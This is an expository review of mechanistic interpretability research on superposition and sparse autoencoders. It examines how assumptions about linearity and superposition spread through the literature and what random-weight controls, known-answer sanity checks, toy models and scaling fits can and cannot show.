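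The inference about independent features goes further than the method allows. If one neuron predicts a property poorly and several together predict it well, the property might be in superposition, or it might be a combination of simpler properties that each have their own neuron. In the study's example, a model could represent a living female soccer player with one neuron for being alive, one for being female and one for playing soccer. The researchers warned that probes cannot easily distinguish such combinations from superposition. They called their evidence "compelling, although not always conclusive" and much of their analysis ad hoc.

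The researchers whom Cho and colleagues cite were already confident, however. In their abstract, they use the words "we show" for superposition in early layers. In their discussion, they claim "the clearest evidence to date" of superposition in full-scale language models and predict that the basic insights will transfer to models such as GPT-4, which was far larger than any model they studied. Cho and colleagues exaggerate a finding that was already presented as strong and general, and they leave out the limits that the researchers had attached to it.

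Keeping those limits would have been easy. Bereska and Gavves summarised the same study in one sentence that included both the superposition in early layers and the dedicated neurons in middle layers. They dropped only one hedge, the word "seemingly", which the original abstract had put before "dedicated".

The sentence in *FaithfulSAE* probably did no harm to the paper's own results. Cho and colleagues tested whether sparse autoencoders become more consistent when trained on text that the language model generated itself. For a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, 29% of latents matched between two autoencoders with different random starting weights when both were trained on the model's own text, and 13% matched when both were trained on a set of instructions called FLAN. This comparison does not depend on how much superposition the model has. Cho and colleagues even questioned a different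 assumption, that an autoencoder finds the one true dictionary of a model's features. Superposition was only background in their paper, so they had no reason to examine it as closely, and a reader would have had little reason to check it.

### Caveats that stayed in print

Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic wrote that they were "pretty persuaded" that features and superposition were "a pragmatically useful theory", but acknowledged that "it still isn't that tested". They thought it quite plausible that some features have several dimensions rather than being single directions. They also said that even if the theory was true, they had only a very limited understanding of superposition and its implications.

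They had similar doubts about their tool. The balance that training strikes between accuracy and sparsity is only a stand-in for interpretability, and they did not know how to choose the right balance or how they would recognise it. They could study precisely how to improve the training score, but they did not know whether a better score brought them closer to interpretability. Three of the paper's authors, Tristan Hume, Tom Henighan and Chris Olah, had also worked on the toy-model study, so at least some of the people who had done most to establish superposition did not regard it as settled.

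The position of these statements probably limited their effect. The conditional "if one believes these hypotheses" is in the introduction, and the remark about testing comes near the end of a very long paper, as the last item in a list of limitations. The abstract acknowledges that the set of features is incomplete and that rigorous evaluation methods are lacking, but it does not mention superposition or linearity. Someone who reads only the abstract and the examples will learn that the method has limits, but not that its premises are largely untested.

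Sharkey and colleagues were more direct in their 2025 agenda. They listed the linear representation hypothesis among the problems with sparse autoencoders, under a heading about assuming it "in nonlinear models", and reported that the strong form was false for some models. They wrote that the field, having put considerable effort into such methods, needed "improved conceptual clarity beyond the idea of superposition". Barez and colleagues still described the field's hypotheses as unproven in their 2026 survey.

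Researchers continued to hedge the claim of universality. Olah thought it likely to be true "to at least some extent", and reprinted the passage from *Zoom In* about what would follow if it were mostly false. Bereska and Gavves found evidence for the weak form but not the strong one. Rai and colleagues called the universality of features "largely unexplored", and cited a study in which only 1–5% of neurons recurred across GPT-2 models trained from different random weights.

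The wording became firmer for linearity and superposition than for universality. One reason may be that the main tool, the sparse autoencoder, did not depend on universality. A researcher can train one on a single model without assuming anything about other models, but looking for more directions than dimensions makes little sense without assuming linearity and superposition.

Researchers have also tested some of their convenient assumptions. Rai and colleagues give the example of layer normalisation, a step that rescales a transformer's activations. Many researchers ignore it, assuming it matters little once training is over. Stefan Heimersheim checked this by briefly retraining a small GPT-2 model without the step, and found that it could be removed. Other researchers complicated the assumption by finding that the step can have a real function, such as helping to regulate a model's confidence.

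Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, suggest a standard for treating such assumptions. They argue for a mathematical theory of how networks learn, and they expect "interim assumptions" about weights, training and performance to be useful until researchers can explain them from first principles. They also note that physicists teach a theory's limits together with the theory. They hope their proposal, which is not about superposition, can help put "solid foundations" under mechanistic interpretability, which implies that they don't consider the present ones solid enough. The 2024 surveys partly meet this standard because they teach the limits, but separately from the methods.

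### How the wording travelled

Much of the influential work appeared on the Transformer Circuits Thread, a website where Anthropic's interpretability team publishes both long technical papers and informal notes. Olah warned that mistakes in his note were "very possible" and compared it to a typical blog post. However, a note and a technical paper look much the same in another paper's reference list.

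The claims also spread through online forums. In 2022 Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge described their early work on sparse autoencoders in a post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research. They titled it "Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders", so superposition was already their starting point. Researchers posted negative results about the method on forums too. Templeton and colleagues cite a post on the related site LessWrong in which Robert Aizi reports that sparse autoencoders found only 9 of 180 expected features in a model trained on the board game Othello.

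Newcomers relied on a few guides. In 2024 Bereska and Gavves noted that the most accessible introductions were scattered across blogs and lists, including several by Olah and by Neel Nanda, who later worked at Google DeepMind. Templeton and colleagues recommended Nanda's guide and annotated reading list as a general introduction to the field. For linearity and superposition, they referred readers to the background section of the toy-model paper. A newcomer who went there to learn why researchers believed the hypotheses would find arguments made in 2022 by some of the same people who gave the reference.

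Nanda's other work shows how closely connected these sources are. He supervised most of the technical side of *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* and, according to its statement of contributions, "shaped the main narrative". The researchers also used his software library and cited his website for browsing neurons. The collaboration began through SERI MATS, a programme that pairs junior researchers with mentors, and the researchers thanked Olah and Trenton Bricken, both of Anthropic, in the acknowledgements. Nanda later co-wrote the 2025 agenda. Such overlap is normal in a young field, but it means that a guide, a study and an agenda that use the same wording are not three independent endorsements of it.

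A small group of laboratories can set a field's vocabulary, but research agendas can spread doubt about that vocabulary just as effectively. Sharkey and colleagues included researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, MIT and more than a dozen other institutions. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, combined their views into one document on behalf of Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder. The document was more sceptical about superposition than either of the 2024 surveys.

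The last channel is the division between mechanistic interpretability and older research on language models. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe examined its history in 2024. As Rai and colleagues summarise their account, the name originally distinguished the field from methods that explain a model using only its inputs and outputs. But language-processing researchers had already spent years studying the insides of models with probes and analyses of attention. Saphra and Wiegreffe identified four meanings of "mechanistic interpretability", and Sharkey and colleagues cite them in calling the label partly cultural. Some researchers had complained publicly that mechanistic studies were "not new", reinvented existing techniques or left out important comparisons.

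This division affected which objections a newcomer was likely to meet. The older literature contains a long debate about what probes can establish, including whether a probe learns the task on its own and whether the network uses the information the probe finds. Some researchers did read work from both sides. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* cites the debate and limits its probes to a few neurons partly in response to it. Rai and colleagues still saw a need, in their survey, to urge the mechanistic community to make more use of related work from outside it.

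## Can tools built on an assumption test it?

Researchers have long had to ask whether a probe detects a property the network represents or has learned to compute that property itself. The question is harder for sparse autoencoders. A probe is trained to predict a property that researchers have already labelled, so it can visibly fail, whereas an autoencoder is trained without labels and always returns a dictionary. The dictionary's entries may look meaningful because of the network, the text passed through it, or the autoencoder's design.

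### What the objective builds in

Written as a formula, and leaving out a constant offset, the quantity that an autoencoder's training tries to keep small is:

‖*x* − *Dz*‖² + *λ*‖*z*‖₁

Here *x* is a list of activations, *z* is the list of latent values, and the columns of *D* are the latents' directions. The first term, the squared error of the copy, builds in linearity, because *Dz* can only be a weighted sum of directions. The second term, the penalty on the sum of the latent values, builds in sparsity, and the researcher chooses its weight, *λ*. The remaining assumption, that features outnumber dimensions, comes from the shape of *D*, because the researcher chooses how many columns it has. Bricken and colleagues chose dictionary sizes in advance, from 512 to 131,072 entries, and trained them all on the same 512 neurons.

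*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), one of the first papers to apply the method to language models, justifies using autoencoders by assuming superposition. Getting a tidy dictionary from an autoencoder does not show that the assumption is true, because other structures also produce tidy dictionaries.

Suppose a layer places the twelve months around a circle, and later layers use only the angle. An autoencoder with twelve latents can give each month its own direction and reconstruct every activation perfectly with one active latent, which is the best possible score. A researcher who found a latent for each month might conclude that the layer stores twelve features in two dimensions, when the network uses a single quantity, the angle. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) argues that implicitly defining a concept as a direction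 determines what counts as recovering a curved concept. Under that definition, a method succeeds if it finds a group of latents whose combinations contain the curve. A method that treated concepts as points would succeed by placing landmarks along it.

Bricken and colleagues knew that the objective could not settle such questions. They took "an agnostic position" on whether models are really composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. The objective uses only the activations, not what the network does with them, so a latent's effect on the network's output can count as independent evidence about the latent. They also preferred a fairly weak algorithm, because a stronger one might extract features that the network itself cannot read from its activations.

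### Each design finds the geometry it assumes

The encoder adds its own assumptions. A latent with a ReLU becomes active when a weighted sum of the activations passes a threshold, so it is active on one side of a flat boundary and zero on the other. It can pick out a concept cleanly only if a flat boundary separates that concept from everything else. In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) worked out the assumptions behind three popular designs and built a fourth, SpaDE, with different ones.

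| Design | How it decides which latents are active | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Each latent has a threshold, and a penalty keeps values small | A flat boundary separates each concept from the others |
| JumpReLU | Each latent stays at zero until its input passes a learned cutoff | The same |
| TopK | The *k* largest values survive and the rest become zero | Concepts differ in angle, and all have the same number of dimensions |
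| SpaDE | Latents compete according to how close the activations are to learned prototypes | Concepts lie some distance apart |

Hindupur and colleagues then made data that broke these assumptions. In one experiment, the concepts were clusters of points in a plane. A straight line could isolate the clusters far from the centre but not those near it. They scored each latent with F1, which is 1 when the latent is active on all of a concept and on nothing else. The best ReLU and JumpReLU latents scored 1 on an outer cluster but never passed 0.5 on an inner one. TopK did somewhat poorly on both, and SpaDE scored 1 on both. In another experiment, five concepts occupied 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. TopK captured 80% of a concept's variance only once *k* exceeded that concept's number of dimensions, so a *k* high enough for the largest concept was higher than the other four needed.

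The inner clusters matter for the linearity hypothesis because a concept can have its own direction even when no flat boundary can isolate it. A ReLU autoencoder can therefore miss a feature that fits the hypothesis, so the hypothesis could be true without justifying the tool.

Since Hindupur and colleagues designed the data to cause these failures, the experiments show that the biases exist, but not how often a language model triggers them. SpaDE also had the most selective latents on activations from a small transformer trained on an artificial grammar and from DINOv2, a vision model. But the concepts there were parts of speech and image classes, which are mutually exclusive, and this may suit a design in which latents compete. Hindupur and colleagues argue that changing an autoencoder's design changes which concepts appear, and they do not present SpaDE as the best design.

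### Bigger dictionaries and the search for atoms

The latents found also depend on the size of the dictionary. As the dictionary grows, a latent for a broad topic is often replaced by several narrower ones, which researchers call feature splitting. For example, a "mathematics" latent might be replaced by "algebra" and "geometry" latents. Splitting could be harmless and only add detail, provided that the narrower latents describe real distinctions and the splitting eventually stops.

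A related problem, feature absorption, follows from the sparsity penalty. Suppose a network has one direction for "starts with S" and a perpendicular one for the word "short", and both are present with strength 1 whenever the word is "short". Two latents, one for each direction, reconstruct this correctly at a penalty of 2. A single latent pointing halfway between the two directions gives the same reconstruction at a penalty of √2, or about 1.4. Training therefore favors a "short" latent that also represents the initial letter. The "starts with S" latent then stays at zero for that word, although it is active on other words with the same initial. Anyone reading a sample of its examples will probably take it for a reliable detector of the letter. David Chanin and colleagues studied this effect with first letters and showed that it occurs in autoencoders trained on real language models.

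If every concept had a smallest unit, large enough dictionaries should stop finding new units, but Patrick Leask, Bart Bussmann and colleagues found no such stopping point in 2025. When they moved latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one, some added information that the smaller one had lacked. They also trained a second autoencoder on the first one's directions, which split many latents into more general ones, such as a latent for Einstein into scientist, Germany and famous person. Larger dictionaries were therefore adding combinations of more general concepts as well as missing details. Dictionaries of the same size also differ when training starts from different random weights.

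This evidence undermines a common reading of the results, in which the latents are the network's features and a larger dictionary is a more complete list of them. It doesn't refute superposition, because a network could have a fixed set of features that this objective fails to isolate.

### Untrained networks and the dead salmon

In 2009, Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis of the time found small regions of its brain whose signal significantly predicted the emotional content of the pictures. The analysis tested a very large number of regions and did not correct for false alarms. If each test has a 5% chance of one, a thousand tests will produce about fifty.

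*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses the salmon to name the failure in which researchers run a complete analysis on a system they know lacks the relevant mechanism and still get an explanation. They can easily make such a system by replacing a neural network's trained weights with random numbers.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, did this with the Pythia language models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained autoencoders on the residual stream of five versions of each model:

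- the ordinary trained model
- the model as it was before any training
- a model with every weight replaced by random numbers, matched in mean and variance to the trained ones
- the same, but with the trained token embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the input
- a control in which a token received a fresh random vector each time it appeared, so that the input carried no consistent information

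The main dictionaries had 64 times as many latents as the residual stream has dimensions, with 32 active at a time, and were trained on 100 million tokens. Heap and colleagues sampled 100 latents from each. A separate language model, with 70 billion parameters, read examples of text that activated a latent and wrote a description of it. The model then used the description to judge whether highlighted tokens activated the latent. Researchers often use scores from this kind of test to measure how interpretable a dictionary is.

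For the largest model, the scores of the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. Measures of how accurately the autoencoder copied the activations showed a similar pattern. For the smallest model, the randomised versions scored noticeably worse than the trained one, but the gap narrowed as the models got larger.

Random weights do not erase the structure of the input. If the input is a sparse sum, *x* = *Dz*, and a layer multiplies it by a random matrix *W*, the output is *Wx* = (*WD*)*z*. This changes the directions but leaves the sparse values *z* the same. Text is sparse because any given word is absent from most positions, and experiments by Heap and colleagues with small random networks suggest that such networks may make their inputs sparser. An autoencoder applied to a random network can therefore find sparse structure that is really there,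 so finding sparse, overlapping directions in a trained network does not show that training put them there.

Defenders of the method replied quickly in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update*, accepting the result but blaming the scoring. Many latents from a random network respond to a single token, and "activates on this token" is the easiest description to get right, so these latents score well without being interesting. One commenter pointed to a latent that tracks position in a text and argued that a random transformer would not produce it. The thread also quotes a control that Bricken and colleagues ran in 2023 on a random version of their one-layer model. They found many single-token latents, as well as some they could not interpret, which were active on seemingly arbitrary parts of contexts such as code. The researchers concluded that training creates richer structure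 than the distribution of tokens alone.

Heap and colleagues reported measurements that support this defence. They calculated how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained models the spread increased in later layers, as expected if latents there stand for more abstract properties. In random models it was generally lower and did not increase in the same way. The dictionaries therefore differed in a way that the popular score did not capture. Heap and colleagues explicitly do not claim that autoencoders learn nothing extra from trained models.

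*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns the random network into a statistical test, which it demonstrates on probes. Researchers apply the same method to the trained network and to *B* randomised copies, and compute

*p* = (1 + number of copies that score at least as well) / (*B* + 1)

With 20 copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. The demonstration used 100 copies. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews beat random guessing at every layer of BERT, an older language model, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on random copies at any layer. Probes for parts of speech passed the test only in the middle layers. Using only the token embeddings of a small Pythia model, a probe explained about 45% of the variation in the latitude and longitude of place names. This fell to about 38% when the embeddings were passed through random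 layers, while the final layers of the trained model did clearly better than the random ones. Because much of what a probe finds is already in the words, the comparison isolates what the trained layers add, and a layer can fail the test even if it contains the information.

### Tests with a known answer

In a random network, the right answer is "nothing learned", but researchers can also construct cases with a known, positive answer. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, generated artificial activations that obeyed the superposition hypothesis exactly. They drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and made each sample a sum of about 20 of them. They then gave four kinds of autoencoder the correct dictionary size and number of active latents.

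When all features were equally common, three of the four designs explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the features (BatchTopK recovered 3 out of 3,200). The fourth, TopK, recovered 99.9%. When some features were much more common than others, as in real data, all four explained 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent.

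Autoencoders can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well and still find the wrong features, even when linearity and superposition are both true. This makes both good reconstruction and failed searches for features weak evidence about whether the hypotheses hold. The searches can succeed, since Heap and colleagues had recovered artificial features almost perfectly with a well-chosen penalty. But Korznikov and colleagues think many earlier tests were too easy, because those tests used only about twice as many features as dimensions.

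Korznikov and colleagues also ran tests on real activations from the language model Gemma-2-2B. They left the network unchanged and randomised parts of the autoencoder. In one version, the latents' directions stayed at their random starting values throughout training. In another, the encoder's weights were frozen in the same way, which largely fixed in advance what would activate each latent. In a "soft-frozen" version, the directions could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values.

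The soft-frozen version nearly matched ordinary autoencoders, explaining 79% of the variance compared with their 85% and scoring 0.88 for interpretability compared with their 0.90. It also did as well as they did on a test of targeted editing. In this test, researchers swap latent values between "Paris" and "Tokyo", trying to change which country the model places Paris in without changing the language it says people speak there.

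Soft-frozen latents had plenty of room to learn, which makes this comparison less damning than it first appears. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can also reach a similarity of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to that starting point, while two unrelated directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The versions with fully frozen parts did clearly worse at copying, explaining 58% and 60% of the variance. Frozen directions also did worse at editing, with scores of 0.57 to 0.62 against 0.72 to 0.74.

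This objection does not undermine the result for single concepts. Korznikov and colleagues picked the one latent that best predicted a property such as sentiment. At one sparsity setting, a dictionary of completely random directions and a trained dictionary both scored 0.70, and the gaps were small at the other settings. Among 73,728 latents, some will match a concept by luck, much as some parts of the salmon's brain matched the photographs. A latent that predicts a concept well is therefore weak evidence when it is picked from a large dictionary, unless the researcher also reports how well the best random one did.

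Korznikov and colleagues call their findings a critique of evaluation methods and "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin found that two of the measures in SAEBench, the standard set of tests, are too unreliable to use at their usual settings. He checked them partly against artificial data for which the correct features were known.

### One network, thousands of explanations

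One response is to rely less on describing activations and more on experiments that change them, as work on circuits does. Many researchers consider such experiments stronger evidence. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether these experiments lead to a single explanation.

They used a network small enough to check every possibility. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They first searched for circuits by running every part of the network that could work on its own, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for every way to read the neurons in each circuit as logic gates that matched the neurons' behavior. They found an average of 535.8 readings per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

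Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting from an algorithm and searching for neurons that carried it out. One algorithm for XOR checks that "A or B" is true and "A and B" is false. Another, with different intermediate steps, checks whether either "A and not B" or "B and not A" is true. The standard test changes an intermediate step in the algorithm, makes the matching change in the network, and checks that the outputs agree. Both algorithms passed perfectly, and between them they fitted the network in 159 ways.

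As the layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but adding gates beyond four did not reduce it further. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that large language models may behave differently, but think that anyone who expects the problem of multiple readings to disappear at scale should show that it does. They found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a larger network that classified handwritten digits.

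An engineer who wants to predict or control a network can use any explanation that works, but a researcher who claims that the network computes something by a particular mechanism needs to have ruled out the alternatives.

Further experiments can resolve some of this ambiguity. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives the example of a network that copies its input *X* to two nodes, *A* and *B*, and outputs 1 if either node is 1. Removing either node alone doesn't change the output, so "only *A* matters", "only *B* matters" and "both matter" all fit. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help choose between *A* and *B*. But setting *A* to 1 when *X* is 0 changes the output to 1, which rules out "only *B* matters". The same experiment on *B* rules out "only *A* matters", leaving "both matter". In a large network, though, nobody knows beforehand which experiments will distinguish the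 candidate explanations.

### What the remedies can rule out

Random-weight controls can rule out that a result comes entirely from the text and the architecture. They also take little compute. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that several versions need no retraining, and that researchers can randomise a single block or rotate the activations at one layer if that fits the question better. But passing such a control shows only that a latent depends on training. The latent may still be a fragment of a curve, or a pattern in the activations that later layers do not use. These controls are also poorly suited to testing superposition, since a random network may pass on the superposition already in its input.

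Tests with a known answer can show that a tool fails under ideal conditions, but not that real networks resemble the artificial case. Korznikov and colleagues built superposition into their data, so passing their test would show that a tool can find superposition where it exists. To test the assumption itself, researchers would also need to try the tool on networks known to lack superposition, such as ones whose features are merely rotated, and check that it distinguishes the two cases. An autoencoder designed with a dictionary larger than the layer has no obvious way to distinguish them.

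Another remedy is to state the rival hypotheses in advance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends declaring which questions an explanation has to answer, which kinds of explanation are allowed, and how to measure error. Researchers should then report the error that remains even in the best explanation of the permitted kind. To test linearity, they would find the best account that uses only linear features and measure what it gets wrong. A large error would count against all such accounts, whereas finding interpretable latents in an autoencoder never could. The procedure cannot exclude a hypothesis nobody listed, and it is not intended for exploratory work, which aims to generate hypotheses.

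The last remedy is to match each claim to its evidence. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use the three-step ladder of causation from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. If activations in one layer predict when a model will refuse a request, researchers can say that refusal is readable from that layer. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, they can say that the intervention works under the conditions they tested. They need stronger evidence to say what the model would have done on one prompt had its activations been different. Joshi and colleagues consider such claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision.

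Training a sparse autoencoder provides the lowest kind of evidence on this ladder. It yields a set of directions that describes the training activations sparsely, but does not establish that the set is unique. An automatic description of a latent predicts when the latent will be active, but not what the latent does. Removing a circuit supports a middle-step claim about the effect of that removal on the prompts tested. Sorting claims this way can expose exaggeration without a new experiment, but it cannot supply the missing evidence.

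Joshi and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with two iron filings, only one of them magnetised. The filings look alike and weigh the same, so more looking or weighing won't distinguish them, but a magnet will. Similarly, the twelve months on a circle and twelve separate features can produce the same dictionary, and larger dictionaries or more activations won't distinguish them. Researchers have to find out how the rest of the network uses the activations.

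## Has superposition been tested?

The superposition hypothesis combines several claims: that small networks can store more features than they have dimensions, that large language models do this too, that this causes their polysemantic neurons, and that networks can also compute new features in the same limited space. The evidence for each claim is different, and evidence for one does not necessarily support the others. The claim about small networks is the easiest to test, because researchers can build such networks from scratch and decide what each one has to store.

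### The toy model

The toy networks of Elhage and colleagues compress a list *x* of *n* made-up feature values into a shorter list *h* of *m* numbers and then rebuild it:

*h* = *Wx*

*x*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*)

Each column of the matrix *W* is the direction of one feature. The second step uses the same matrix, transposed, so the network reads each feature along the direction in which it stored it. The bias *b* adds a constant to each output, and a negative bias can cancel a little interference before it reaches the ReLU. Training minimises the squared error of every rebuilt value, weighted by an importance *I* that the researchers assign to each feature:

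*L* = Σ *I*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ)²

A feature is zero with a probability that the researchers choose, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1.

The ReLU makes extra features worth storing because it removes any interference that pushes an absent feature's output below zero. The remaining harm comes mainly from features that are present together, which is rare if features are sparse.

### Two features in one dimension

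The smallest case has two equally important features and one dimension. Each feature is active with probability *p*, independently of the other. Suppose the network stores them with weights +1 and −1 and no bias, so that *h* = *x*₁ − *x*₂. When only one feature is active, both outputs are correct. When both are active, the network outputs their difference for the larger one and zero for the smaller one, so each output is off by the smaller value. The square of the smaller of two random values between 0 and 1 averages 1/6, so the total squared error over the two outputs averages 1/3 when both features are active. This happens with probability *p*², so the overall average squared error is *p*²/3.

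The alternative is to store one feature perfectly and always guess the mean of the other, *p*/2. The loss is the variance of the missing feature, *p*/3 − *p*²/4. Sharing gives a lower loss whenever *p* is below 4/7.

| Probability that a feature is active | Cost of sharing | Cost of keeping one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.213 | 0.107 |
| 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.104 |
| 0.2 | 0.013 | 0.057 |
| 0.05 | 0.0008 | 0.016 |
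| 0.01 | 0.00003 | 0.0033 |

Sharing causes errors only when the two features occur together, while dropping a feature causes an error every time it appears. At *p* = 0.05, dropping causes about 19 times as much error as sharing. The threshold also depends on importance. If the second feature matters only a tenth as much as the first, sharing is better only when *p* is below 0.16, because each time the features occur together, the more important one is also affected.

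Elhage and colleagues trained ten networks of this size for each of many combinations of sparsity and importance. The networks switched abruptly between ignoring the second feature, sharing the dimension between both features, and giving the dimension to the second feature alone, much as the calculation predicts. Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the version without biases exactly and found another solution, in which both features point the same way and the network in effect stores their sum. This happens when both features are common and important. When they are equally important, its loss is *p*/3 − *p*²/4, the same as for keeping one feature and guessing the other, so the threshold is still 4/7.

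With five features and two dimensions, the trained networks stored only the two most important features when all five were always active. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the networks stored four, in two opposite pairs, and at 90% they stored all five in a pentagon. Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI independently reproduced the basic results.

Elhage and colleagues tested whether small networks can learn to store more features than they have dimensions, and found that they can. A negative result would have counted against the superposition hypothesis, which they wrote "may be comfortably dismissed" if networks could not do this. The calculation also shows that storing features this way is sometimes a small network's best option.

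### What the toy model leaves open

The toy model builds in the conditions that favour superposition. Its features are sparse and outnumber the dimensions, and its loss rewards the network for reconstructing each of them. A language model is trained to predict the next token, and nobody knows how often its features are active or how important they are. If a layer had few features, or features that were often active, the same theory would predict no superposition.

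Elhage and colleagues argued that the toy model matched what researchers had seen in real networks. For example, the same layer often contains both polysemantic neurons and neurons that respond to a single feature. Polysemantic neurons are also more common in the later layers of InceptionV1, where features are presumably rarer. But these observations all concern polysemanticity, which could have causes other than superposition. The first open question they list is whether there is a statistical test for detecting superposition.

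Later theory has mostly dealt with how many features a layer can represent. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that a layer can represent exponentially many features, in a form that later layers can read linearly, if only a few are active at once. But Elhage and colleagues point out that if every feature has a fixed chance of being active, adding features also increases the number active at once, and capacity then grows only in proportion to the layer's width. Neither calculation measures how much of this capacity a trained model uses.

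### Looking for shared neurons in language models

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* probed for more than 100 features in models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, but its main evidence for superposition came from 21 compound words, such as "social security" and "prime factors". The models process each of these as two tokens whose combined meaning differs from their separate meanings. A probe for "social security" had to respond to "security" after "social", but not to "security" after other words or to other words after "social".

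Many individual neurons distinguished a particular phrase almost perfectly in a narrow sample of text, but they also responded to unrelated phrases in a wider sample. The researchers added up the activations of three neurons that responded to "social security", and the total separated that phrase almost perfectly from every other combination they had observed. Each neuron responded to a different set of unrelated phrases, so few other phrases strongly activated all three.

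Phrases of this kind are an easy case for superposition. Only one two-word phrase can end at any given token, so two such features are never active together and cannot cause the errors that simultaneously active features cause in the toy model. The finding is therefore a poor guide to features that often occur together.

The study did provide some evidence against a rival explanation, that the features are merely rotated relative to the neurons. If they were, individual neurons should predict phrases no better than random directions do. But the 50 best neurons in a layer did better than the 50 best directions from random coordinate systems, which makes an arbitrary rotation unlikely, at least for these phrases. Weaker evidence came from early layers, where neurons tended to have large input weights and large negative biases, as the researchers had predicted from an idealised model of superposition.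 But a neuron dedicated to a single phrase would also need a negative bias, to keep either word from activating it alone.

According to the study's appendix, showing superposition conclusively "requires identifying more features than neurons". The researchers did not do this. They probed for 21 phrases, and the smallest model had about 12,000 neurons. They argued instead that GPT-3 probably has information about more people than it has neurons (5 million), and they considered it "evidently true" that features outnumber neurons.

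Whether a model needs superposition depends on what counts as a feature. Elhage and colleagues discuss an example from neuroscience with sixteen objects, each with one of four shapes and one of four colours. Eight neurons, four for shape and four for colour, can identify every object without superposition. A model might similarly recognise many names from a smaller number of shared parts. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* gives a reasonable argument, though not a measurement, for doubting that this would be enough, since a model has to detect a particular sequence of tokens before it can recall facts about the person.

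The study therefore supports the claim that some neurons in early layers help detect many unrelated phrases, but it assumes the larger claim that features outnumber neurons.

### Trying to count features with a dictionary

Later in 2023, Bricken and colleagues tried to find the features themselves by training sparse autoencoders on a layer of 512 neurons. One autoencoder had 4,096 latents, eight times the number of neurons, and many of them were interpretable. If the layer represented at most 512 features, one might expect a dictionary that large to run out of distinct things to describe. Some latents responded to easily checked sets of tokens, such as Arabic script or DNA sequences. For these, the researchers measured how much more likely the expected tokens were when the latent was active.

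Finding more interpretable latents than neurons does not show that the layer had learned more features than it had neurons, because interpretable latents would be likely either way. The researchers chose the dictionary's size, text contains far more than 512 recognisable patterns, and autoencoders produce high-scoring latents even for networks with random weights.

Templeton and colleagues repeated the exercise in 2024 on activations from the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet. Fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. About 12 million latents in the largest dictionary were active at least once in the sample. That is surely far more than the number of dimensions in the residual stream, although Anthropic has not published the model's size. The researchers also checked whether changing selected latents, such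 as one for the Golden Gate Bridge, changed the model's output as expected.

Such interventions show that a direction affects the model's behavior, which a description of activations cannot. They would support superposition if researchers found more directions with separate effects than there are dimensions. Testing selected latents does not establish this, because a latent's direction may be a mixture of a small number of more basic directions that the model uses.

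Shi and colleagues propose a stricter count that includes only features whose directions overlap and which a single decoder can recover to a stated accuracy. If a layer has more of these features than dimensions, it stores more features than it could with perpendicular directions. Researchers can calculate this number for a toy model, but for a language model they would first need a list of features obtained without a method designed to find superposition.

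So for the inner layers of language models, the only support for the central claim comes from methods that assume it. The probing study was based on the assumption that features outnumber neurons, and the autoencoder studies used dictionaries with more entries than the layers had dimensions.

### Predictions about width, errors and experts

A language model's final layer, the output head, does have a known list of features if tokens count as features. It gives each token in the vocabulary its own direction and uses these directions to score which token comes next. The vocabulary is usually much larger than the number of dimensions, so the directions have to overlap. Researchers can test whether this overlap has the consequences that the theory predicts.

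Liu and colleagues (2025), whose work Shi and colleagues review, predicted how a model's loss should change with its width, *m*. If many directions are spread evenly through *m* dimensions, the squared overlap between two of them averages 1/*m*. In their toy model, the loss from interference falls in the same proportion, so doubling the width halves it. They then fitted a curve to open language models of different widths and found that the part of the loss that depends on width fell as *m* to the power −0.91 (± 0.04). At that rate, doubling the width would reduce this part of the loss by about 47% instead of 50%.

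This is better evidence than finding another interpretable latent, because the exponent could have been very different. But the measured exponent is below the prediction by about twice the stated uncertainty, and mechanisms other than interference may also give an exponent near 1. Even in the toy model, the exponent changes if a few features are much more common than the rest. Liu and colleagues found that token frequencies fell within the range where the 1/*m* prediction should apply. They examined only the output head, so superposition has been tested as an account of how loss depends on width only for that part of the model. Shi and colleagues suggest testing whether interference also predicts how the loss changes when the width or the statistics of the features change.

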